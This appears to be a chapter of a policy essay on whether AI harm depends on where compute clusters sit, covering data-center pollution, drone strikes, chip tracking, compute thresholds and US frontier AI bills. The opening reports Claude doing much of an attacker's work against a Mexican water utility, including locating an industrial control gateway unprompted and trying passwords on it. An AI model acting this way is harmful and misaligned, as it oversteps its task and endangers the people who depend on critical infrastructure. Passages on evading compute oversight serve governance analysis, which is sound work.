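Some of the harm that AI could help cause would fall on one place. In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico. The attack was part of a months-long campaign against several Mexican government agencies (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial control security company Dragos, describes how Claude did much of the technical work. Without being asked to look for industrial equipment, Claude identified a server that connected the office network to the systems that run the utility's equipment, and tried many passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached those systems.

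If the attack had succeeded, the people at risk would have been those who depended on the utility. A planner could map the affected area in advance, though its boundary would follow the pipes and might not be very circular. Officials could decide beforehand how to warn people and where to send tanker trucks. This would be a sensible arrangement, quite similar to an emergency planning zone.

But an emergency planning zone for this attack would surround the waterworks, not the compute cluster. The danger to a household in Monterrey would have been the same whether the attacker's requests ran on chips in Virginia or in Ireland, and people living near those chips don't drink Monterrey's water. Moving the cluster also would not protect the next city an attacker chose. Better passwords and monitoring at the utility would protect its customers against attackers using any model, or none. Dragos recommends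 such measures. It also found that the attacker's techniques were mostly well known, and that Claude's main contribution was speed.

Biological misuse, which Anthropic considers one of the most serious risks, follows the same pattern. If someone releases a pathogen with the help of an AI's advice, the outbreak starts at the release site and spreads from there. The danger to other people depends heavily on how close they are to the first cases, and not on how close they are to the computer that ran the AI.

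### Whether better measurement would reveal a distance

Regulators can draw a boundary around a reactor partly because they can measure radiation dose in rem. Harm from AI has no equivalent unit. The break-in at Hugging Face involved 41 servers and four code repositories, the espionage case involved more than 300,000 identity records, and the Yemen case involved a rocket that apparently failed. No agreed method exists for adding up or comparing these harms. Anthropic tries to judge "uplift", meaning how much more harm a person does with AI than without it, by looking at speed, scale and depth. That is a reasonable start, but it does not produce a number regulators could use in a license.

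So it is fair to ask whether harm from AI really has no distance curve, or whether nobody has yet measured it well enough to find one. The reactor calculation helps here, because it keeps the size of a release separate from how much the air dilutes it. In the same way, the harm at a distance r from a cluster could be written as:

H(r) = Q × D(r)

Here Q is the size of the harm at its source and D(r) is the fraction that remains at distance r. Almost all the missing measurements are of Q. Engineers already know quite well that D(r) is 1 at every distance for anything that travels as data.

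Whether a boundary can exist depends on how D(r) changes with distance. In the plume formula, doubling the release, Q, moves the boundary outward by only about 60 percent. If D were inversely proportional to distance to the power 0.1, doubling Q would move the boundary to 1,024 times its original distance, and a small error in Q could put it on another continent. If D does not fall with distance, the harm is above the limit everywhere or below it everywhere. A better estimate of Q would then help a regulator decide which clusters need a license by showing whether the harm exceeds the limit, but it would not give a radius.

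The measurement objection is stronger for harm that depends on where people and businesses are. A survey might find more AI-related fraud near large data centers because many of them are in rich countries, where many people have money to steal. To find out whether the cluster's location caused the fraud, researchers would have to see what happened when a company moved the same workload elsewhere. If the fraud stayed where the victims were, then distance from the cluster had not been protecting people from it.

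Network delay could also make distance matter in a few cases. A trading program that competes in millionths of a second performs worse if its model is a thousand miles away, and so does a machine that needs instant instructions. But anyone who needs fast reactions can run a smaller model nearby. The Russia-based team that Anthropic caught was designing its drones to carry a small language model so they could choose targets without waiting for a distant cluster.

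## When the location of a data center does matter

A compute cluster's location matters because its generators pollute the local air, an enemy can bomb it, and the country it is in determines which laws apply to it and who can inspect it. The pollution and the risk of attack are good reasons to keep clusters away from people, even if the models they run are not.

### Gas turbines on the Tennessee border

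The best measurements of local harm come from Colossus 2, a data center in South Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX. Connecting a large data center to the grid can take years, so xAI generates power with gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In a lawsuit complaint published by the environmental law group Earthjustice, the civil rights group NAACP alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 and ran them without an air permit. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that emails between regulators later showed 59 unpermitted turbines, about twice as many as the company had admitted.

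Mississippi issued a Clean Air Act permit for the site in March 2026 (Wittenberg 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*). The permit covers 41 permanent turbines with catalytic equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The temporary turbines lack that equipment.

*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) estimates how much NOx the Southaven site emits, using a satellite instrument that scans North America every daylight hour. The researchers calibrated the method on seven power plants that continuously measure their own emissions. They estimated that Southaven emits an average of nearly 900 kilograms an hour, about 19 times the 47 kilograms an hour in the permit for the permanent turbines (95 percent confidence interval: 11 to 26 times). The satellite would not have detected the site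 if it had emitted at the permitted rate.

Turbine exhaust dilutes in the wind much as a radioactive plume does. In air of average stability, Briggs's curves put the concentration 10 kilometers downwind at about 1/29 of the concentration at 1 kilometer. At that rate, catalytic equipment that cut emissions 19-fold would protect neighbors about as well as moving the turbines seven times farther away. Hot exhaust rises before it spreads, so the worst air may be a mile or more from the fence, but reactor designers make the same tradeoff between distance and engineering.

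The harm also extends beyond any likely setback. The NAACP cites a study of the 41 permanent turbines that estimated $30 million to $44 million a year in health damage from fine particles, with measurable effects in Germantown, North Memphis and Hernando, roughly 10 to 15 miles away. That averages about $23 to $34 a year for each of the roughly 1.3 million people in greater Memphis, so the total is made up of small harms to many people, as with the population dose from a reactor.

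Some evidence suggests a modest effect. Researchers who modeled the turbines at xAI's first Memphis site, using emissions the company reported, estimated a rise of about 1 percent in fine particles, though the air there already exceeded the national limit. The Southern Environmental Law Center's timeline, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, cites a study of NASA data that found a 3 percent rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived. Both figures are for the earlier site and are of little use for estimating the effect of 59 turbines without catalytic controls.

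Pollution from a data center's gas turbines is harder to control when it crosses a state line. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) describes one such hotspot and points out that a state pays to control its own emissions but doesn't bear the damage they cause next door. Regulators can also treat such turbines as temporary, although the company that leases them out depreciates them over 25 years. Other towns are likely to face the same problem, because the gas capacity planned to directly power American data centers nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts.

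A judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi, so the case is going ahead (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, the plaintiffs allege emissions of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. These emissions don't depend on what Colossus 2 computes. The exhaust would be the same if the turbines powered an aluminum smelter, and it would disappear from Southaven if the data center got all its power from a plant in Arkansas.

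### Setbacks, noise and water

Neighbors in Southaven began complaining about turbine noise in November 2025. A setback works well against noise because sound from a distant source loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Larger plants need larger setbacks. If one turbine is quiet enough for a house 300 feet away, 59 identical turbines need about 2,300 feet, because they produce 59 times the sound power and the intensity of sound falls with the square of the distance.

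Local zoning already sets minimum distances for data centers, though they are usually much shorter than those for reactors. In September 2024, Fairfax County, Virginia, adopted a rule that keeps new data center buildings at least 200 feet from neighboring residential property, about a thirteenth of a half-mile reactor exclusion distance. The county also generally keeps data centers a mile from Metro stations, but it does so to save the land for homes and offices.

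Other places have tightened approval instead of setting a distance. In March 2025, neighboring Loudoun County, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, ended automatic approval in the districts that had allowed it, so supervisors now hear each new proposal. St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data center proposals for a year in August 2025, after residents objected to a large project near the city's drinking-water wells.

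Officials applying these rules consider factors such as noise, height, screening and water, as they would for a warehouse or a factory. In Fairfax, a data center must stand 200 feet from houses whether it trains frontier models or stores family photos. Even a complete halt to construction would not restrict the models themselves. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, want governments to prohibit superintelligence, but they oppose a national ban on new data centers because companies could still build dangerous systems abroad or in existing ones.

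A data center's effects on water and electricity supplies depend on which aquifer and grid it uses, more than on its distance from homes. A data center that removes 100 megawatts of heat entirely by evaporating water uses about 950,000 gallons a day. If this causes a shortage in a town that shares its aquifer, moving the data center five miles farther from the houses but over the same aquifer would not help, while moving it next to a different town with plenty of water would. A data center can also strain power lines and raise bills for customers a hundred miles away on the same grid. To plan for these harms, planners need maps of the water and power networks, and a zone drawn at a fixed distance around the building would be of little use.

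### The advice to build away from cities

The nearest thing to a population-distance rule for compute comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a national security paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper recommends "placement of AI infrastructure far from population centers", among other measures to keep the peace between AI powers.

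The advice follows from their theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which governments don't seek AI dominance because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure. A government that feared another's project could first use covert operations to spoil training runs and, if those failed, destroy the data center.

A threat to bomb a data center is more believable if the bombing would not kill thousands of people in nearby apartment buildings. Those deaths would also make the attack much more likely to start a wider war. Putting data centers in remote places therefore protects bystanders and keeps the threat believable. A government that wanted to shield its data center could build it in the middle of a city.

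Reactor siting rules don't address this danger. Under section 50.13 of the NRC's regulations, a company does not have to design a reactor to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States, although it must have guards against smaller threats. The population criteria cover accidents that start in the reactor itself. A cluster that fails without being attacked might catch fire or spill some diesel fuel, as many industrial buildings might.

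How far a cluster should be from a city depends on the weapon used to attack it. An American military rule for the blast from stored explosives requires occupied buildings to be about 40 × W^(1/3) feet away, where W is the weight of explosive in pounds. That is about 190 feet for a drone carrying 110 pounds of explosive, and about 410 feet for one carrying ten times as much. Flying fragments reach farther, and a drone that misses can hit something else along its route, so a cautious planner would leave more room. But the blast distance reaches 4.6 miles only with a weapon roughly as powerful as a 100-kiloton nuclear warhead. For ordinary drones and missiles, siting the cluster in an industrial park at the edge of town may protect the public almost as well as siting it in a desert.

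Critics have focused on the deterrence theory itself. Rivals would have to know that a project was close to success, and nobody can be sure what that would look like from outside. A government might also respond to the threat by hiding its cluster in a mine. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, accepts the basic premise that the approach of superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone not building it. But the advice about cities doesn't depend on the whole theory, because it makes sense whenever someone might bomb a data center.

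### Attacks on data centers in 2026

In early 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones attacked American-owned data centers in the Gulf. More than six months later, Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted as *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Amazon told customers to move their data to other regions and gave no date for finishing repairs. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that some customers lost data permanently.

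In October, Ukraine struck data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. A fire at the Sasovo site stopped all operations in a complex of tens of thousands of servers, according to HWSW's *Dróntalálat érte a Yandex egyik legnagyobb adatközpontját* (2026). Reports of damage soon covered three Yandex sites (Ofonagoro, *Drone Strikes Hit Three Yandex Data Centers, Disrupting Digital Services*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that drones also hit the country's largest data center, a 63-megawatt facility at Kaluga, and knocked parts of it offline.

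The strikes appeared to be aimed at Russia's plans for AI, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. They are evidence that an army will use drones against a data center partly because of what it might compute. They weren't the preemptive attacks that Hendrycks and his coauthors describe, since the two countries were already at war and nobody thought Yandex was close to superintelligence.

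Sasovo is a town of fewer than 30,000 people, about 200 miles from Moscow. Its location did not prevent the attack, and the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* does not imply that it would. Distance from a city reduces the number of bystanders, but the safety of the machines depends on air defenses and the range of the attacker's drones.

Attack is also the one local danger that depends heavily on the workload. A cluster that rivals believe is training a decisive military AI is a more likely target than an identical building that handles payroll, so its neighbors face a greater risk. But a company may choose the site years before anyone knows what the cluster will train, so a siting rule based on the risk of attack would have to cover every cluster big enough to be worth attacking.

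### Whose laws and inspectors reach the cluster

A regulator in Washington can order an inspection of a cluster in Virginia, but it needs the Emirati government's consent or some leverage over the owner to inspect an identical one in Abu Dhabi. That leverage usually comes from the supply of chips, because American companies design most advanced chips and the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022.

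Export permission can be tied to a particular site. In 2024 the Commerce Department created a program that let a foreign data center receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment, if its owner passed a security review and agreed to on-site inspections. The United Arab Emirates later spent years persuading American officials to sell it top chips, and the Trump administration gave it the same access as European countries. The UAE's planned 5-gigawatt complex would use about 80 times as much power as the Kaluga data center. But a place with favorable export rules can still be too dangerous to build in. After the Iranian strikes, OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the complex by September 2026.

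Conditions on a data center site achieve little if the chips are moved elsewhere. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is uncertain because it has to allow for undetected smuggling. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had studied, with two colleagues, ways to check where chips are.

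The favored method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. If a chip sold to Singapore answers a server there within 2 milliseconds, it can be no more than 200 kilometers away, because the signal can't travel faster than light does in fiber. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The smuggler could still extract the chip's secret key and answer from a computer in Singapore, so the key has to be hard to extract.

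A 200-kilometer circle around Singapore also includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. This hardly matters for export controls as long as the circle contains no part of China. But a circle that large would be useless for checking whether a cluster is 10 miles from a town.

Feldgoise and his colleagues required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only signal timing and physical inspections met all four conditions. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. They would still keep inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

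A government has to know where chips are to inspect them or cut off their next shipment. Location checks are incomplete, though, and critics doubt they are worth much, because a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, as Tech Policy Press points out. A customer in Beijing can also rent the chip over the internet, without smuggling anything.

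### Where the chip-tracking bill stands

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require, within a year of enactment, some form of location check on advanced chips sent abroad. In the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, one option is "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination". Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" visits need not be random, so an owner with notice could move the evidence before the inspectors arrived.

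In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which the chipmaker Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Nvidia did not put that in writing or confirm it. But on November 30 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI computing would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

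The bill is not yet law. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense act. His was the last approval needed, and Congress has passed the act every year for more than half a century. One of the other bills would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. A location check cannot detect that use. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, wants chips tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to".

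### Distance from people and choice of place

| Reason to care about location | What a better location would change | Does it depend on the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine exhaust | More distance from people lowers each person's exposure | No |
| Noise | More distance from homes makes it quieter | No |
| Water and electricity | Another water source or grid can take the strain off the present one | Only through how much the cluster uses |
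| Physical attack | More distance from people puts fewer bystanders at risk | Yes, because it affects who attacks |
| Jurisdiction | Another country has different laws and inspectors | Only if the law treats some models differently |

Exhaust, noise and the risk of attack can each justify keeping a cluster away from people, but they call for different distances. The distance for exhaust should be measured from the turbines, which may be miles from the chips, while a blast zone should surround whatever an enemy is likely to hit. Choosing a remote site to solve one problem can also worsen another. A site with a weak grid connection may need more turbines of its own, and a desert site may have very little water.

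Jurisdiction depends on which country a data center is in, regardless of distance. Moving a cluster from El Paso across the Rio Grande to Ciudad Juárez would put it under Mexican law and beyond the ordinary reach of American inspectors, while moving it 2,000 miles to Boston would leave it under the same federal laws, with the same agencies able to inspect it.

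## Attaching duties to the workload instead of the building

A law can attach duties to a training run wherever it takes place. If the law covers every American company that trains a model with more than a certain amount of computation, a company has the same duties in El Paso as in Boston, and keeps them if it moves the run halfway through. The duties attached to enriched uranium already apply wherever the fuel goes.

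To apply a rule to a workload, lawmakers first define which workloads the rule covers. The developer measures the computation, and any company that rents out the chips checks who its customer is. The developer then reports the workload to a regulator or asks for approval, and inspectors check whether the report is true.

### Thresholds in current law

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, both use a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and California's is 10²⁶, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication.

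A developer whose model crosses the EU threshold, or who learns that it will, has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model should be exempt from these duties. The Commission can also impose them on a model below the threshold.

In California, a developer with a model above the threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, but it does not need permission to train or release anything. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European and Californian duties are the same wherever the developer's chips are.

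### Estimating the computation

The standard estimate for training a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, counting repeats. As the model processes a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, for a total of about six per weight per token.

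The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the EU threshold but 38 percent of California's. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold.

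Some models use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU threshold. Putting all 671 billion weights into the formula would give a figure 18 times larger, above the threshold. The smaller figure is correct because unused weights add no operations, so a law that relies on the formula has to specify which weights count.

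A regulator can check the result against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, on Nvidia H100 chips that can do about 989 trillion operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, above California's threshold. The 6ND estimate implies that they averaged about 35 percent of full speed. A regulator therefore could not have determined from chip-hours alone which side of the threshold the model was on. In its guidance, the European Commission accepts either method and asks for an estimate accurate to within 30 percent.

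All of this depends on what the developer chooses to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that none includes an independent technical way to verify a reported total or detect an omitted training run.

### One training run at several sites

In 2025, Google reported that it had trained its Gemini 2.5 models on several groups of 8,960 chips, spread across more than one data center. Each group worked on different examples with its own copy of the model. After each step, the groups combined their results and made the same change to every copy, so the data centers were all training one model.

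Google did not publish the number of groups, but the speed of the chips shows why a rule on single sites could miss such a run. One group can do about 4.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, it would need almost two years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a developer runs eight groups at that speed for 100 days, two at each of four sites. The run would total 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, but each site would do only 2.8 × 10²⁵, so a rule that applied the threshold to each building would not cover any of them.

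Other companies are also building data centers to train models across several sites. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that a new data center in Atlanta would share training jobs with one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away, over dedicated fiber. Researchers have also developed methods that let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging results with the others. These methods need much less network capacity, so a regulator can't reliably identify joint training by looking for very fast cables between buildings.

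Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report large computing clusters and their locations. It defined a cluster as machines in a single data center, with fast connections between them and a top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips, so a company with 60,000 chips in each of two buildings would have had no cluster to report. A separate duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of the number of buildings. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

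*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) avoids the problem by defining a cluster as any set of chips that works as a single system, even if the chips are far apart.

To apply a threshold to a cluster like that, a regulator has to add up the computation at every site:

C = Σ nᵢ × pᵢ × uᵢ × tᵢ

For each site i, n is the number of chips, p is the top speed of one chip, u is the share of that speed the chips achieved, and t is the time they spent on the job. The 1962 reactor method added up the releases from linked reactors at one site, but a compute rule also has to add up the compute used across sites that may be in different states or belong to different companies.

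The developer can most easily add up a run's operations across data centers, since its software coordinates the whole job. A regulator could then ask each data center how many chip-hours it supplied to the run, using a common name or number to identify it. If the sites' records imply 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and the developer reported half that, an inspector could ask about the discrepancy. The total also has to include earlier work on the same model, or a developer could stop just below the threshold, save the weights and call the rest a new run. California's law deals with this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training.

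### Many customers at one site

A large cloud data center may serve thousands of unrelated customers. If a regulator closed it because one customer had trained a dangerous model, a hospital's records system and a retailer's website could go down too. The customer that trained the model could load a saved copy somewhere else and continue.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that the fault can have little to do with the building. Modal, a cloud service, carried some of the agents' commands. Licensing its buildings would have put the duty on a company that had neither trained the agents nor set their task.

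Cloud companies can still help by finding out who their customers are, as banks already do under "know your customer" rules. In the computing equivalent that Ansari describes, a provider would verify a customer's identity, including its real owners and key staff, and ask what it wants the chips for. Ansari also describes a proposal by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. The provider would not have to look at the customer's data or code.

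At the 35 percent rate from the Llama example, California's threshold is about 80 million H100-hours. If the first warning came at a tenth of that, a developer could avoid it by dividing a 90-million-hour job among twelve shell companies, each using 7.5 million hours from a different provider. But at $2 an hour, each shell company would spend $15 million, which would give a provider that checked ownership good reason to investigate an unknown firm. Providers that shared their findings might discover the same owner behind all twelve, but the scheme could work if they didn't share them.

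Customer checks also don't cover developers that own their chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on its own clusters, so no cloud company had it as a customer for that training run.

### The three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

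| Proposal | What it mainly regulates | Who would test models | Federal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The developer | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The model, at release | Independent organizations | Approve or refuse a release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The developer and the model, including use inside the company | Government evaluators | Set safety standards, block releases, and limit the pace of development |

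The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill in July. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes duties that grew with the developer's size, including independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. That version would have overridden some new state laws on the same subjects, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan would leave stronger state laws in place. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July version, has not formally joined the revised one.

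Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing, since a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, but the idea then lost support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* instead describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that developers write and publish. Even so, Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official.

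The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would apply earlier in development. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and again before the company sold it. The regulator would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models. CAISI could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Computation is such an input, so CAISI could presumably limit the size of a training run. A reactor license similarly limits a plant's power, but the limit on training would apply to the developer at any site.

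How well a duty works depends heavily on when it applies. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model, so a rule that required approval only at release would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act might have covered that model earlier, depending on whether a test inside the company counts as internal deployment. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. An emergency power to halt models would take effect almost immediately.

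Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three proposals doesn't include a siting condition. The sponsors' summary of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), doesn't include one either. It lists safety frameworks, incident reports, more openness from developers and civil penalties. Short summaries can leave out minor provisions, but a limit on where companies may build data centers would probably have been mentioned.

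### The building as a place to inspect

Even if the legal duty belongs to the developer, an inspector may want to start at the data center. Sastry and colleagues made the best-known case for this in February 2024, arguing that computation is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models because it needs physical equipment. Large-scale training takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it detectable. A government can keep chips from a buyer and count both the chips and the operations they perform. A few companies also dominate the main steps in making the chips. Data sets and algorithms, by contrast, are very easy to share with anyone.

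A site visit can help establish how much computation a facility could do. Suppose an inspector counts 100,000 H100 chips. At 35 percent of full speed, they could do enough computation for a model above California's threshold in about 33 days. If the owner has never reported a model of that size, the inspector can ask to see what the chips have been doing. A register of large clusters would serve the same purpose, and would record their locations without limiting where companies may build them.

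The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would require a plan for federal oversight that includes proposals for automated monitoring of AI hardware.

In an April 2026 review, Ansari is less optimistic about how much monitoring is possible. The review sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness, from ones companies could use now to ones that are still speculative. Cloud companies' billing records are ready because the companies already keep them. Electricity meters are ready for finding large clusters, but they can't distinguish a training run from a climate simulation that uses as much power. According to Ansari, no published study reports how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

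Software that classifies workloads does better. One set of classifiers used signs such as power, network traffic and memory use to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Suppose 20 of a data center's 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the software is wrong about 5 percent of each kind. It would correctly flag 19 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs, so most of its alarms would be false. An inspector could easily sort through 68 jobs. The bigger concern is a developer that disguises training as another workload, because nobody has systematically tested the software against that.

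The most direct method would be a tamper-resistant meter on each chip that counted its operations. H100 chips already have counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's basic software can access them. One proposed design would put 10,000 small security blocks on every chip, each with a limited allowance of computation. Together they would use less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread.

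Even before the meters are ready, a regulator with legal power over a domestic company can compare billing records, electricity use and the developer's own logs, and penalize the company if it lies. The meters matter more for treaties, where one country has to check another that may be trying to deceive it. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature.

### How thresholds age

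A fixed threshold can become too low for one purpose and too high for another. The compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a threshold that covers only the largest model today will, in two years, cover any model trained with at least a sixteenth of the leading model's compute. The regulator may then be spending its time on models that no longer stand out. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly.

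Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. In 2024, researchers at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. If that continues, matching the performance of a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A regulator that keeps raising its threshold to track the largest models would then miss smaller ones with abilities that had worried it not long before.

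DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after the largest Llama 3.1 model and scored about as well or better on many tests, with less than a tenth of the training computation. A regulator concerned about Llama's abilities would have had reason to watch DeepSeek too, but the EU threshold would have picked out only Llama. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged this weakness of compute thresholds and also warned that specialized models could be dangerous with little computation. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold, which helps, but it has to notice them first.

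Lawmakers could use a developer's revenue or spending as a second test, as California does with revenue. This would exempt small firms and universities, but it could also exempt a new company with a very capable model and few sales.

### Computation after training

A training total also leaves out the computation a model does once it is in use. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, so a 500-token answer from a model with 405 billion weights takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model writes 100,000 tokens before it answers, it uses about 200 times as many operations. A model that is good at working step by step may then solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, with the same weights and training total.

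Counting inference as well would not fully solve this. Suppose 1,200 agents, the number on the message board in the Hugging Face incident, ran on a model of that size and produced a million tokens each. Together they would do about 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold. A limit low enough to catch them would also cover an enormous amount of ordinary business. The agents differed from that business in that they were breaking into another company's computers, which counting operations would not have revealed.

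Training and use are also getting harder to separate. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) are inference, but they contribute to training, so California's total should include them. If the developer later gives the finished model better tools or more computing time per answer, the model may become more capable without any new training to count.

A compute threshold is therefore most useful as a first filter. A regulator can use it to identify, early and with fairly little effort, the few developers to examine. Someone then has to assess what those developers' models can do.

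### Evaluators inside the company

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at operating reactors, where they walk through the plant, watch the operators and read the maintenance records. Some AI policy proposals use the same idea but would place the inspectors with the developer. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes independent examiners inside AI companies, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff called for a law requiring independent monitors at all AI companies.

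A reactor inspector belongs at the plant because the hazard and most of the evidence are there. For AI, much of the evidence is in the developer's records. Wijk and colleagues, for example, relied on transcripts at OpenAI to reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in. An inspector at the data center would have seen racks of chips running normally. An evaluator at the company can also follow a model from a training run in Wisconsin to a test in Georgia and on to its release, without a new appointment in each state.

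Staffing such a program looks manageable, at least for now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and argues that, at that scale, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that a requirement to assess each model before release is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every frontier release, which depends on having enough staff and tools.

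The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent organizations instead. These organizations could hire specialists faster than the government can, but if developers choose and pay them, they have a reason to please the developers. The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has already told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, Hashim and colleagues report.

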